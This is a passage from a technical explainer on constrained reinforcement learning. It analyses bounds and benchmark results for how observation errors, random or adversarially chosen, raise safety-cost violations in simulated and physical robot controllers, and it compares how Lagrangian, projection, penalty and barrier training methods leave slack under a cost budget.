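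Suppose that γ is 0.995, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments, that the largest cost per step is 1, and that some state has a $p_s$ of 1. Suppose also that $L\varepsilon$ is 0.01, so that errors change the agent's action at most 1 per cent of the time. The added term in the episodic bound is then

$$0.02 \times (200 + 1592) \times (1 + 199) \approx 7{,}170.$$

An agent that violates the constraint at every step forever has a discounted cost of $1/(1-0.995) = 200$, so the bound is about 36 times the highest possible cost. With a budget of 5, the bound excludes some possible costs only if $L\varepsilon$ is below about 0.0012. To guarantee that errors add no more than 5 to the cost, $L\varepsilon$ would have to be about 0.00006, or one changed action in 17,000.

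Liu and colleagues call the bound tight because the added term vanishes when there is no error or when the policy's actions don't depend on its observations. That is a useful check, but any bound proportional to $L\varepsilon$ would pass it. In the stricter sense, a bound is tight if some case reaches it, and no case can reach 7,170.

Lobel and Parr (2024) explain why bounds of this type become so large in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. The simulation lemma, a standard result, limits how much a policy's value can differ between two slightly different environments. Its usual proof adds a new error at every step as if earlier errors had not already affected some of the probability, so after enough steps the errors add up to more than 100 per cent. Lobel and Parr instead track how much probability the two environments still have in common, which shrinks towards zero but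 cannot go below it.

Their result also applies here, because a misled agent and a correctly informed one also produce two slightly different processes. Suppose the misled agent has a 1 per cent chance of acting wrongly at each step. The chance that it has made no mistake in its first $t$ steps is at least $0.99^t$. In the worst case, the first mistake leads to the maximum cost at every step from then on. The added cost is then

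$$\frac{1}{1-0.995} - \frac{0.99}{1 - 0.995 \times 0.99} \approx 134.$$

The same reasoning gives about 114 for an undiscounted episode of 200 steps. The table compares the bounds using the same numbers for each, with cost substituted for reward in results that were originally about reward.

| Calculation | Largest added cost |
|---|---|
| Episodic bound of Liu and colleagues | 7,170 |
| Earlier bound of Zhang and colleagues | 800 |
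| Standard simulation lemma | 400 |
| Highest discounted cost possible | 200 |
| Tight bound of Lobel and Parr | 134 |
| Each wrong action costs one step, then the agent recovers | 2 |

Lobel and Parr show that their bound is tight by constructing a two-state case that reaches it, in which an error can move the process into a state it can never leave. In a safety problem, this would be a robot that falls into a pit and incurs a cost at every later step. The last row of the table describes the opposite case, in which the next correct action undoes the damage. A 1 per cent chance of losing one step then adds up to 0.01 × 200 = 2. None of the bounds takes into account whether the agent can recover from a mistake, although this can change the added cost from 2 to 134 with identical values of $L$, ε, γ and $C_m$.

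The bounds are more useful for showing which quantities matter. Larger errors, a policy that reacts more sharply to its observations, higher costs per step and a longer horizon all raise the possible damage. Liu and colleagues also interpret the $p_s$ term to mean that a safe policy should keep its distance from unsafe states. The car example supports that advice, but the bounds barely support it. With γ at 0.995, lowering $p_s$ from 1 to 0 reduces the one-step bound by only half a per cent. The episodic bound uses the largest $p_s$ of any state, whether or not the policy ever visits that state, so a policy cannot improve its bound by staying farther from unsafe states.

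Slack, the unspent part of the budget, does not reduce the added term either. The proof bounds how far the cost rises above its nominal level, and that bound contains neither the budget nor the slack. If we keep the nominal cost in the last step of the proof, the bound on total cost becomes κ minus the slack, plus the same added term, so each unit of slack offsets one unit of extra cost.

A car that drives at the speed limit for all 200 steps has a slack of 5 in its cost budget, and random errors raise its cost from 0 to 100. If it instead uses the budget by speeding for 5 steps, the errors raise its cost from 5 to 102.5. The first car's slack therefore makes almost no difference to how far it exceeds its cost budget.

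## How much do measured violations rise when observations are wrong?

The simple car was easy to analyse because we knew its policy and how its speed responded. Liu and colleagues measured the effect of observation errors on trained neural networks in six simulated robot tasks. They released the results in 2022 and presented them at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2023. Later researchers have reused their tasks, error types and trained policies.

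### Violations in six simulated tasks

Liu and colleagues trained their policies with PPO-Lagrangian, which combines the PID Lagrangian method with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that changes the policy only slightly at each update. A car, a drone and an ant each learned two tasks, Run and Circle. The Run tasks all work like Car-Run, with reward for progress and cost for speeding or leaving a corridor. In the Circle tasks, the robot earns the most reward by moving quickly around a large circle. Parts of the circle lie outside two boundary lines, and each step beyond the lines adds a cost of 1.

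The budget was 5 in every task, and the error size ε was 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the other robots. Each figure in the table is an average over 50 episodes from each of five separately trained policies. Every column uses the same policies, so the differences between columns come from the errors.

| Task | Steps | Cost with no error | Random error | Error chosen to raise cost | Error chosen to raise reward |
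|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 200 | 0.16 | 16.66 | 184.04 | 184.08 |
| Drone-Run | 100 | 0.00 | 20.53 | 79.00 | 78.82 |
| Ant-Run | 200 | 1.30 | 2.24 | 65.56 | 120.68 |
| Car-Circle | 300 | 1.32 | 29.56 | 38.56 | 89.23 |
| Drone-Circle | 300 | 4.55 | 14.26 | 24.14 | 20.01 |
| Ant-Circle | 300 | 4.47 | 4.86 | 67.43 | 80.59 |

Random errors pushed the average cost over the budget in four of the six tasks. Car-Circle had the largest increase and ended at about six times the budget. Both ant tasks stayed within budget. The 0.39 increase in Ant-Circle could easily be chance, since the costs had a standard deviation of about 8.

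A single episode can look safer than the average. On their project website, Liu and colleagues show a video of the Car-Circle agent staying inside the boundaries despite random errors, although its average cost under such errors was almost 30.

Random errors still did less harm in Car-Run than they did to the simple car, which violated the limit on about half its steps. The cost in Car-Run was equivalent to a violation on about 8 per cent of steps, which corresponds to a clearance of about 1.4 standard deviations under the formula for normal errors. The trained cars therefore probably drove slightly below the limit. They may have learned this because PPO tries random actions during training, and any resulting violations count towards the budget.

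Chosen errors did far more harm. In Car-Run, they led to a cost of about 184 in 200 steps, with a standard deviation below 1, so the car was probably in violation almost continuously once it had picked up speed. It also earned 11 per cent more reward, which means it travelled roughly 11 per cent farther.

### Errors that raise reward and errors that lower it

In Ant-Run and Car-Circle, errors chosen to raise reward led to about twice as much cost as errors chosen to raise cost. They also led to more cost in Ant-Circle, about the same in Car-Run and Drone-Run, and clearly less only in Drone-Circle.

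The errors chosen to raise cost were therefore not the worst case, and in several tasks the search failed to find much worse ones. In Drone-Circle, errors chosen to change the policy's action as much as possible led to a cost of 42, more than either kind of error in the table.

The lemma that every tempting policy exceeds the budget helps explain why observation errors that raise reward are so harmful. In the Run tasks, the obvious way to earn more reward is to go faster. The errors raised reward in all three Run tasks and in Ant-Circle, so someone monitoring only reward would not have noticed a problem.

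The lemma does not explain the other two tasks. Errors meant to raise reward instead lowered it by a third in Car-Circle and by 83 per cent in Drone-Circle, and the robots also left the safe region.

By contrast, the errors chosen to lower reward left the average cost at 1.17 or less. A robustness test that measures only lost reward, as tests in ordinary reinforcement learning often do, could therefore miss the errors that matter most for safety.

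### Why unspent budget gave no protection

The Drone-Run policies used none of their budget of 5 before random errors were added, yet the errors raised their cost by 20.5. The Ant-Circle policies were only about half a unit under budget, and their cost rose by 0.4. Across the six tasks, the rank correlation between slack (unused budget) and the increase in cost is 0.43, so if anything, policies with more slack did slightly worse. Six tasks are too few to read much into that correlation, but there is no sign in these results that slack protects a policy.

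Clearance could explain the pattern if the drones flew just below their speed limit. Liu and colleagues have some indirect evidence that closeness to the hazard matters. They applied the errors that change actions the most, either at every step or only in the tenth of states with the highest predicted cost. Limiting the errors to these risky states raised the cost from 4.9 to 21.9 in Car-Circle and from 0.04 to 3.7 in Car-Run. In both drone tasks, however, errors at every step led to a higher cost.

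*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It tested Car-Run policies that drove more slowly than the PPO-Lagrangian policy and earned 7 to 15 per cent less reward. Chosen errors of up to 0.10 caused these slower cars no cost. Errors of 0.20 led to costs between 29 and 68, compared with 257 for the faster car. We would expect this if the slower cars had more clearance. But their policies were trained with a different algorithm, FOCOPS, so they may differ in other ways too.

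Policy smoothness could be one such difference, and the PPO-Lagrangian policies for Car-Run seem to react strongly to their observations. Fan and colleagues give the task's speed limit as 1.5. If the policy receives speed in the same units, an error of 0.05 would make the simple speed controller drive only about 3 per cent too fast. The trained car travelled 11 per cent farther, so its policy either overreacted to the speed error or also responded to errors in other quantities.

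The robots also move differently. An ant walks by coordinating many joints, so random errors may largely cancel over a few strides. This would explain why random errors barely affected the ants, while deliberately chosen errors raised their costs to between 66 and 121. The ants were close enough to the hazard for persistent errors to push them into it.

The number of observed quantities matters as well. Suppose a policy's action depends equally on $d$ quantities, each with weight $w$. If all of them are wrong by ε in the most harmful direction, the action shifts by $dw\varepsilon$. If each error is instead drawn independently and evenly from −ε to ε, the errors partly cancel, and the shift has a standard deviation of $w\varepsilon\sqrt{d/3}$. The ratio is

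$$\frac{d w \varepsilon}{w \varepsilon \sqrt{d/3}} = \sqrt{3d},$$

or about 2.4 for two quantities and 20 for 130. A policy with many inputs can therefore withstand random errors easily and still be very vulnerable to chosen ones.

Finally, the same ε can be a larger error in some tasks than in others, since 0.025 may be large for one quantity and negligible for another, depending on the units. Liu and colleagues also gave the car larger errors than the other robots because its tasks were simpler and easier to train. Comparisons between robots are therefore less reliable than comparisons between types of error for the same robot. We cannot determine how much each of these explanations contributes from total costs and rewards alone.

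### Testing the same policies with larger errors

Fan and colleagues also retested four of the PPO-Lagrangian policies that Liu and colleagues had released, one for each car and drone task. They used random errors of 0.10, twice the original size for the car and four times for the drone. Without errors, average costs were between 0 and 0.7.

Episodes in the Run tasks were longer than before, so the next table gives cost per 100 scheduled steps. Its last column is a prediction from the formula for normal errors. The prediction uses the clearance implied by the original result and assumes that a larger error moves the robot proportionally farther.

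| Task | Liu and colleagues, smaller errors | Fan and colleagues, errors of 0.10 | Prediction for errors of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 8.3 | 11.3 | 24 |
| Car-Circle | 9.9 | 13.0 | 26 |
| Drone-Run | 20.5 | 42.9 | 42 |
| Drone-Circle | 4.8 | 3.9 | 34 |

The prediction almost equals the measured cost in Drone-Run but is about double it in both car tasks. The comparison is rough because the original figures average five policies, while Fan and colleagues ran one policy for 20 episodes. Even so, clearance and error size alone do not seem enough to predict the cars' violations.

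The prediction is far too high for Drone-Circle, probably because many episodes ended early. When Fan and colleagues chose errors to do harm, raising the error size from 0.01 to 0.20 increased the cost per step from 0.092 to 0.264 and the share of episodes that ended early from 4 to 94 per cent. The total cost per episode fell from 55 at an error size of 0.05 to 43 at 0.10, because the drone had less time to incur cost. Many flights may also have ended early in Liu and colleagues' Drone-Circle tests, since both kinds of chosen error in their main table reduced reward there by about 80 per cent.

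*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that counts an episode as a failure if the agent exceeds its cost budget or does not complete its task, so an agent that crashes early is not counted as safe. The tester repeats the episodes over a grid of ordinary sensor and actuator noise levels, and at each level uses the number of failures to calculate an upper limit on the true failure rate. For example, 45 successes in a row show with 90 per cent confidence that the agent fails less than 5 per cent of the time. The tester needs no access to the policy's network, so a buyer could test a controller whose design the supplier keeps secret.

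Keeping a controller secret does not protect it from harmful errors, however. Fan and colleagues chose their errors using only recordings of safe driving and their own simulations. At the largest error size they plotted for each task, average costs rose from almost nothing to 257 in Car-Run, 256 in Drone-Run, 125 in Car-Circle and 55 in Drone-Circle. They also tested a policy in the driving simulator MetaDrive, where each step above 10 kilometres per hour adds 1 to the cost. Errors of only 0.007 raised the average cost from 0.01 to 11.9, while reward fell by just 4 per cent.

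Their results also show that a low cost under chosen errors may mean only that the search for worst-case errors was poor. In Car-Run, their chosen errors of size 0.05 led to a cost of only 1.88, less than random errors of the same size caused. Liu and colleagues, who had full access to the policies they tested, measured a cost of 184 in the same task, with the same error size and shorter episodes.

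### Errors that build up over time

In most of these experiments, the error can change direction completely from one step to the next. Xu and colleagues limited how much the error can change per step, as with a drifting sensor, and loosened the limit during each episode. They trained ten PPO-Lagrangian policies per task and ran each for 50 episodes. Two of the tasks use a rolling ball instead of a car. The table gives the average costs for policies with no special protection against errors.

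| Task | No error | Random error | Error chosen to raise cost | Error correlated over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 7.78 | 7.16 | 76.36 | 75.44 |
| Ball-Run | 4.55 | 5.20 | 10.59 | 241.54 |
| Car-Circle | 0.18 | 0.22 | 25.58 | 2.72 |
| Car-Run | 0.00 | 54.52 | 282 | 30.78 |

Some of these figures need checking. The 282 for Car-Run is the only average in the results without two decimal places, so a decimal point may be missing. In Ball-Run, the cost without errors and its standard deviation (4.55 and 6.58) match Liu and colleagues' figures for Drone-Circle. Two more pairs of Ball-Run figures, from policies trained to resist errors, match the earlier paper's results for other tasks. Three such matches are unlikely to be coincidences and may be copying mistakes. The rise to 241.54, the most dramatic result in the table, is also from Ball-Run, so it needs confirmation.

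Errors correlated over time did about as much damage as uncorrelated ones in Ball-Circle and much less in Car-Circle. This makes sense because Xu and colleagues hold both kinds to the same maximum size. A search that doesn't require correlation already includes every correlated error, so adding the requirement cannot make the true worst case worse. The correlated errors were also meant to both lower reward and raise cost, and Liu and colleagues had found that errors that lower reward tend to keep robots away from the hazard.

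With random errors in Car-Circle, Xu and colleagues measured a cost of 0.22, compared with 29.56 in the earlier experiment. Their policies also earned much less reward without errors, 175 compared with 447. If the two versions of the task are similar enough to compare, the newer policies may have driven more slowly or farther from the boundary, which would give them more clearance.

### A hybrid car's battery

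*Constrained Optimal Fuel Consumption of HEV* (Yan and Sun, 2024) applied the same tests to a simulated Toyota hybrid car on a standard 11-kilometre driving cycle. The policy observes the car's speed and battery charge, and sets the engine's power output. It earns more reward when the car burns less fuel, and incurs a cost that grows as the battery charge moves further outside a permitted range.

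Real cars have to estimate battery charge from quantities such as voltage and current, so the observed charge is never exact. Yan and Sun ran four trained policies for 50 episodes each with observation errors of up to 0.015.

| Type of error | Average cost | Fuel used (grams) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.83 | 334.1 |
| Random | 3.85 | 334.4 |
| Chosen to raise cost | 5.27 | 333.8 |
| Chosen to raise reward | 10.31 | 329.8 |
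| Chosen to change the action most | 2.57 | 335.6 |

Random errors made almost no difference. Errors chosen to raise reward nearly tripled the cost and saved about 1 per cent of the fuel, presumably because the car drew more energy from its battery. These errors did more harm than errors chosen to raise cost, as in most of the robot tasks.

The increases are much smaller than in Car-Run, probably in part because small violations add almost nothing to the measured cost here. Battery charge also changes slowly, so random errors have time to cancel out. And because the policy has only two inputs, a chosen error has less advantage over a random one. The absolute figures are uncertain because the cost without errors had a standard deviation of 3.5.

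### Physical robots

Fan and colleagues also tested a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. They trained a PPO-Lagrangian policy on the robot itself, allowing it to exceed a speed limit on 5 per cent of steps. The finished policy exceeded the limit on 4.2 per cent of steps, using most of its budget, as we would expect of a near-optimal policy. Each test drive lasted up to 300 steps, and the errors affected the 130 numbers the policy receives from its camera and motion sensors.

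For these drives, Fan and colleagues measured cost as the percentage of steps on which the robot drove or turned too fast, plus any steps it missed after leaving the track. The cost was 9.0 per cent without added errors and 8.0 per cent with random errors of size 0.1, and the robot stayed on the track in both cases. Random errors twice as large also made no clear difference. With errors chosen to do harm, the robot left the track in 17 of 19 drives and the cost rose to 65 per cent.

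This policy had little unspent budget, yet random errors did not increase its violations. Most of the random errors probably cancelled across its 130 inputs. The robot had also learned with its own imperfect sensors, so training favored policies that left room for ordinary noise. However, only five drives used random errors of size 0.1, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

Other robots are trained in simulation and exposed to real sensor noise only afterwards. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) reports 500 trials of such a policy on a Clearpath Jackal, a four-wheeled robot. To make the policy cautious, training constrained the average of the worst outcomes instead of the overall average, and the policy kept the robot more than half a metre from obstacles. Task completion fell from 98.3 per cent in simulation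 to 90.0 per cent in the real trials, which had sensor noise and delayed actions. The safety rate hardly changed, at 99.1 per cent in simulation and 99.2 per cent in the real trials. Under a less cautious policy, the same robot came closer to obstacles than the half-metre limit allowed.

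## How do Lagrangian and projection-based training differ in the margin they leave?

Most of the policies in those experiments came from PPO-Lagrangian, yet some finished with their whole budget unused and others with almost none left. Another training method might leave a more consistent margin. Lagrangian methods penalize the agent for cost, while projection-based methods try to keep each new policy within the budget. All the costs below come from agents with correct observations.

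### How the price of cost rises and falls

A Lagrangian method repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy $\pi_k$ for a batch of episodes and estimate its cost, $V_c(\pi_k)$.
2. Adjust the price λ according to how far that cost is from the budget, but never let it fall below zero:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(V_c(\pi_k) - \kappa)\big).$$

3. Change the policy slightly in the direction that increases $V_r - \lambda V_c$.

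The step size η sets how quickly the multiplier λ changes. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that control engineers call this rule integral control. Because λ is a running total of past excess cost, it responds late. When the cost first exceeds the budget, λ is still too low to stop the rise. By the time the cost is back at the budget, λ is too high and pushes the cost well below it.

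A toy model shows the cycle. Suppose the budget is 5 and the correct value of the Lagrange multiplier λ is also 5. The cost and λ both start at zero. In each round, the cost changes by 0.2 × (5 − λ), and then λ changes by 0.2 × (cost − 5).

| Round | Cost | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| 13 | 10.0 | 5.7 |
| 21 | 4.7 | 10.0 |
| 28 | 0.0 | 5.0 |

If training stops after round 13, the policy's cost is twice its budget, but if it stops after round 28, the cost is zero. The task and method are the same in both cases, so the slack in the final policy depends only on when training stops. In real training, the curvature of reward and cost usually damps the cycle somewhat, but Stooke and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simulated four-legged robot, with λ lagging the cost by a quarter of a cycle throughout training.

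The rule does pin down the average cost. Over $N$ rounds in which λ stays above zero, the changes in λ add up to η times the total excess, so

$$\text{average excess cost} = \frac{\lambda_N - \lambda_0}{\eta N}.$$

If λ stays within some range, the average excess shrinks towards zero as training continues, however large the swings are. An agent whose cost alternates between 15 and 35 therefore seems to match a limit of 25 exactly if we average its cost over enough of its training.

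A larger η makes the swings shorter and smaller, but when Stooke and colleagues raised it far enough to remove them, λ jumped between extremes and the agents earned less reward. The proofs that Lagrangian methods converge assume that λ changes more slowly than the policy, but a small η can leave the policy over budget for many updates before the penalty takes full effect.

Starting with a high Lagrange multiplier (λ) doesn't reliably help either. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) tried an initial λ of 1,000 on a simple simulated robot in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, which introduced CPO. The robot stayed within its limit but could lose much of its reward. They also argue that the protection would not last, because λ falls while the agent is under budget. Their simulated ant, trained with λ starting at zero, roughly met its limit until it learned to run, at about the 350th update. Its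 cost then rose faster than λ could adjust.

### Damping the cycle

Stooke and colleagues' PID rule sets the price from three quantities instead of one:

$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I + K_D\,\partial\big).$$

Here Δ is the current excess cost, $I$ is the running total of past excess (never below zero), and ∂ is the rise in cost since the previous update, or zero if the cost fell. The designer chooses the three coefficients $K$. Setting $K_P$ and $K_D$ to zero gives the ordinary Lagrangian rule.

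The proportional term, $K_P\Delta$, raises the Lagrange multiplier as soon as the cost passes the budget. In the toy model, setting $K_P$ to 2 and keeping $K_I$ at 0.2 reduces the peak cost from 10 to 6.9. The cost then falls steadily to 5.2 by round 28. The derivative term, $K_D\partial$, can act earlier because it raises the multiplier while the cost is climbing towards the budget.

In one robot task, Stooke and colleagues found that proportional control also damped the oscillations at limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. In another, it kept reward high over a much wider range of step sizes. Adding derivative control removed the remaining overshoot and slowed the cost's approach to the limit.

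PID control makes the final cost more predictable but isn't designed to lower it. Stooke and colleagues describe the limit as a setpoint, the value a controller is meant to maintain. The integral term keeps adjusting λ until the cost reaches that value, unless λ is already zero.

Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, attack the same delay by making the price respond to how steeply cost changes with the policy's parameters. While the policy is over budget, the effective price is

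$$\lambda + \frac{\alpha\,(V_c - \kappa)}{\|\nabla V_c\|^2},$$

apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. The setting α, between 0 and 1, controls how strongly the policy corrects itself. Where cost changes steeply, a small change to the policy goes a long way, so the method adds less to the price. Recovery is slower there. Their simulated humanoid took an average of 6.2 rounds of training to return below its limit from steep regions and 2.3 from flat ones. The extra term disappears once the policy is within budget, and Belouadah and colleagues prove that the corrected problem has the same solutions as the original. So this method isn't designed to leave slack either.

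### Keeping each update within the budget

Each CPO update solves for the nearby policy that would earn the most reward while staying within the budget, and no Lagrange multiplier carries over from one update to the next. "Nearby" means inside a trust region, the set of policies whose action probabilities differ from the current policy's by at most δ on average. The difference here is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

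Each update works as follows:

1. From a batch of episodes, estimate the current cost and how reward and cost would change with each of the network's parameters.
2. Treat both changes as linear, and find the step with the most estimated reward that stays in the trust region and keeps estimated cost at or below κ.
3. If no policy in the trust region appears to meet the budget, ignore reward and take the step that reduces cost fastest. This is the recovery step.
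4. Shorten the step if necessary, until the batch's estimates satisfy the constraints.

*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) introduces PCPO, which updates the policy in up to two steps. The first takes the best step for reward inside the trust region, ignoring the budget. If the resulting policy appears to exceed the budget, the second moves it to the closest policy that appears to meet it. The distance can be measured between the networks' parameters or between the policies' action probabilities. Because the projection starts from a policy that has already improved its reward, the agent can keep learning the task while it recovers from a violation. Yang and colleagues argue that CPO's recovery step can be slow because it only reduces cost.

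When a policy violates the cost constraint, PCPO projects it onto the set of policies that satisfy the constraint. The closest point in that set lies on its edge, so the projection targets a policy whose cost equals the budget, which leaves no margin. Projection doesn't change a policy already inside the set, but the next reward step may push it outwards again.

The abbreviation PCPO can cause confusion. In *On-Policy Algorithms*, part of the documentation for the safe reinforcement learning library OmniSafe, the list of methods expands it as "Proximal Constrained Policy Optimization". Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization, a separate method from 2025, has the same initials.

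### How much CPO's guarantee allows

Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on how far one CPO update can exceed the budget. If each update solved the trust-region problem exactly, the new policy's cost would satisfy

$$V_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le \kappa + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\;\gamma\,\varepsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

$\varepsilon_c$ is the largest amount, over all states, by which the expected future cost changes if the agent follows the new policy for one step and the old policy from then on.

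If δ is 0.0001 (the value Yang and colleagues use), γ is 0.995 and $\varepsilon_c$ is only 0.1, the last term is about 56, or 11 times a budget of 5. Typical violations are much smaller, but a policy can exceed its budget and still satisfy the bound, and the bound doesn't ensure any slack. Yang and colleagues prove the same bound for PCPO when the current policy is within budget. If it is over budget, their bound is looser, and it loosens further as the excess grows.

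The practical algorithm can exceed even this bound because it relies on two more approximations. One is the linear estimate of cost. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that the estimates CPO uses match the true returns and their gradients at the current policy, but become less accurate as the policy moves away from it. Suppose cost depends on a single parameter θ as $V_c = \theta^2$, the budget is 5, and θ is now 2. The cost and its slope are both 4, so the linear estimate allows θ to rise by 0.25. The true cost there is $2.25^2$, or about 5.06, which is over budget. A second update using the new slope brings the cost down to 5.0002, still slightly over.

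The other approximation comes from sampling. OmniSafe's default batch is 20,000 steps, or 20 episodes of 1,000 steps. If the cost of an episode has a standard deviation of 20, the batch average has a standard error of about 4.5. A policy with a true cost of 29 would then appear to meet a limit of 25 in nearly one in five batches.

Achiam and colleagues also derived a safer update that adds an allowance for approximation error to the estimated cost. They did not use it in practice because it permits only tiny steps when γ is close to 1. It also wouldn't leave a lasting margin, because the allowance is proportional to the square root of the KL divergence between the old and new policies, so it vanishes as training converges and the updates become small.

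### Projection methods that also use a price

The two families overlap. FOCOPS works out new action probabilities for each state, favouring actions whose benefit for reward outweighs λ times their effect on cost. It then projects the policy onto the set that the network can represent, by finding the network that comes closest to those probabilities. That set is not the same as the set of policies within budget. The budget acts through λ, which starts at 0.1 and cannot exceed 100 in the version that Tomilin and colleagues tested in CRAX.

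*Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (2022) introduced CUP, which takes a reward step and then projects the policy towards the budget, as PCPO does. Belouadah and colleagues class both CUP and FOCOPS as methods that solve for a policy and a multiplier together. Even CPO uses multipliers to solve the small optimisation problem inside each update, but, as Achiam and colleagues explain, it computes them afresh each time, so no outdated multiplier can make it overshoot.

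### Penalties and barriers

Penalties and barriers, two other ways of enforcing a budget, look similar but affect slack differently. The difference is easiest to see with the earlier policies A and B, where the budget is 5 and mixing the two policies earns 5 more reward for each extra unit of cost.

P3O subtracts a penalty proportional to the cost above the budget, so policies within the budget are not penalized. If the penalty is 6 per unit of excess, it outweighs the reward gained by exceeding the budget, and the best mixture has a cost equal to the budget of 5. If the penalty is 4, the added reward outweighs it, and policy B is best, with a cost of 12. A large enough penalty therefore keeps the agent from exceeding the budget, but no penalty of this form encourages it to leave a margin.

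A barrier acts inside the budget. Interior-point policy optimization (IPO) adds a logarithmic term to the reward and maximises

$$V_r + \frac{1}{t}\log(\kappa - V_c),$$

where $t$ sets the strength of the barrier. As the cost approaches κ, the logarithm falls without limit. At the best policy, the reward from one more unit of cost, λ, equals the loss from moving closer to the barrier, $1/\big(t(\kappa - V_c)\big)$. Rearranging gives

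$$\kappa - V_c = \frac{1}{t\lambda}.$$

With λ at 5, a $t$ of 0.2 leaves one unit of slack and a $t$ of 20 leaves a hundredth of a unit. The slack is smallest when λ is large, which is when allowing more cost would raise reward the most. Stooke and colleagues note that the method settles on a policy that is not quite optimal, requires tuning the barrier, and normally needs to start from a policy within budget. The last condition can fail when the network is initialized randomly or when cost estimates are noisy.

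### Where trained policies end up

Only the barrier method's design favors leaving slack when the budget binds, but the measured costs show a different pattern. Belouadah and colleagues trained 12 methods on nine tasks with a cost limit of 25, and averaged each method's cost over the last 100 rounds of training. The table covers seven of the tasks. The first three limit a robot's speed, and the others require the robot to reach goals or buttons while avoiding hazards. EPO is a penalty method in which a second network sets the penalty.

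| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | PID Lagrangian | CPO | IPO | EPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 24.3 | 25.3 | 19.6 | 26.6 | 13.9 |
| Humanoid | 25.5 | 26.4 | 18.3 | 30.4 | 13.1 |
| Hopper | 22.6 | 21.4 | 28.1 | 27.1 | 12.1 |
| CarButton | 25.8 | 32.7 | 33.3 | 34.7 | 24.2 |
| CarGoal | 26.8 | 24.6 | 27.4 | 27.1 | 25.2 |
| PointButton | 24.1 | 24.0 | 25.0 | 28.6 | 24.3 |
| PointGoal | 22.0 | 25.1 | 26.9 | 27.5 | 24.6 |

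PPO-Lagrangian's average cost was within three units of the limit on every task in the table, as we would expect from the formula for average excess cost. CPO stayed clearly below the limit with the ant and the humanoid, while earning about 3 per cent less reward than PPO-Lagrangian, but it exceeded the limit with the hopper and in most of the navigation tasks. PCPO left more slack than CPO with the humanoid, where its cost was 14.7, but it earned 27 per cent less reward than PPO-Lagrangian. Its cost in PointGoal was 27.1.

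IPO exceeded the limit on eight of the nine tasks, even though it is designed to leave slack. Noisy estimates or a bad start may explain this, because a barrier cannot keep a policy within a budget the policy has already exceeded. EPO left the most consistent slack in the speed tasks, roughly half the limit, but almost none in navigation.

Tomilin and colleagues used CRAX for a longer test, training for 500 million steps with ten runs per task and then testing the final policies. They did not include CPO, PCPO or CUP, so FOCOPS is the closest to a projection method in their comparison. The next table averages their results over three difficulty levels of eight tasks, again with a limit of 25.

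| Method | Navigation and reaching: mean cost | Over the limit | Locomotion: mean cost | Over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 21.5 | 1 of 12 | 10.8 | 0 of 12 |
| PID Lagrangian | 24.1 | 5 of 12 | 9.3 | 0 of 12 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 4 of 12 | 4.6 | 0 of 12 |
| P3O | 25.5 | 7 of 12 | 12.6 | 0 of 12 |

The margin depended far more on the type of task than on the training method. In navigation and reaching, costs clustered around the limit. In locomotion, P3O used about half its budget on average, and the other methods used less.

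Much of that unspent budget reflects easy tasks or agents that had barely learned, so it isn't a useful safety margin. At the easiest level, an agent trained without a constraint had a cost of only 15.0 on a path with hazard zones and 20.2 under a low ceiling. The limit ruled out little there, so a constrained agent had little to gain from using the whole budget. Other agents had barely learned the task. FOCOPS had a cost of 6.2 on the easiest path, but its reward was a tenth of PPO-Lagrangian's. On the hardest version of a task in which a six-legged robot must keep some feet off the ground, all the constrained methods in the table had costs below 2 and rewards of almost zero.

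A large margin can also come from slow learning rather than caution. In the middle level of Point Goal, PPO-Lagrangian had a cost of 7.3, which was 17.7 below the limit, and a reward of 16.7. FOCOPS had a cost of 24.6, nearly the whole budget, and a reward of 73.3. PPO-Lagrangian left more of its budget unused because it hadn't learned how to earn more reward with it.

The margin a Lagrangian method leaves also depends on its underlying learning algorithm. Tomilin and colleagues applied the same kind of multiplier rule to soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns from stored experience instead of only its latest episodes. In the easiest Point Goal task, the SAC version finished with a cost of 5.4, while PPO-Lagrangian's was close to 25. In a task that limited an ant's speed, the SAC version's cost was 0.4.

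### Where the benchmarks disagree

In a case study of four tasks, OmniSafe calls CPO and PPO-Lagrangian "radical", meaning that they accept more violations in pursuit of high reward, and calls PCPO and P3O "conservative". These labels describe costs over the whole of training. Yang and colleagues also found that PCPO had 15 to 66 times less violation than CPO during training, for the same reward, in two tasks with a simple robot.

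In OmniSafe's results, whether a method is Lagrangian or projection-based does not predict the finished policy's cost. This table shows averages of the published costs after 10 million training steps, again with a limit of 25.

| Method | Six speed-limit tasks: mean cost | Over the limit | Eight navigation tasks: mean cost | Over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 12.8 | 1 | 32.6 | 5 |
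| PID Lagrangian | 11.4 | 0 | 30.2 | 6 |
| FOCOPS | 13.3 | 1 | 33.7 | 7 |
| CUP | 13.9 | 0 | 78.6 | 7 |
| CPO | 12.1 | 0 | 40.1 | 8 |
| PCPO | 13.6 | 0 | 42.8 | 7 |
| P3O | 38.3 | 2 | 50.3 | 8 |

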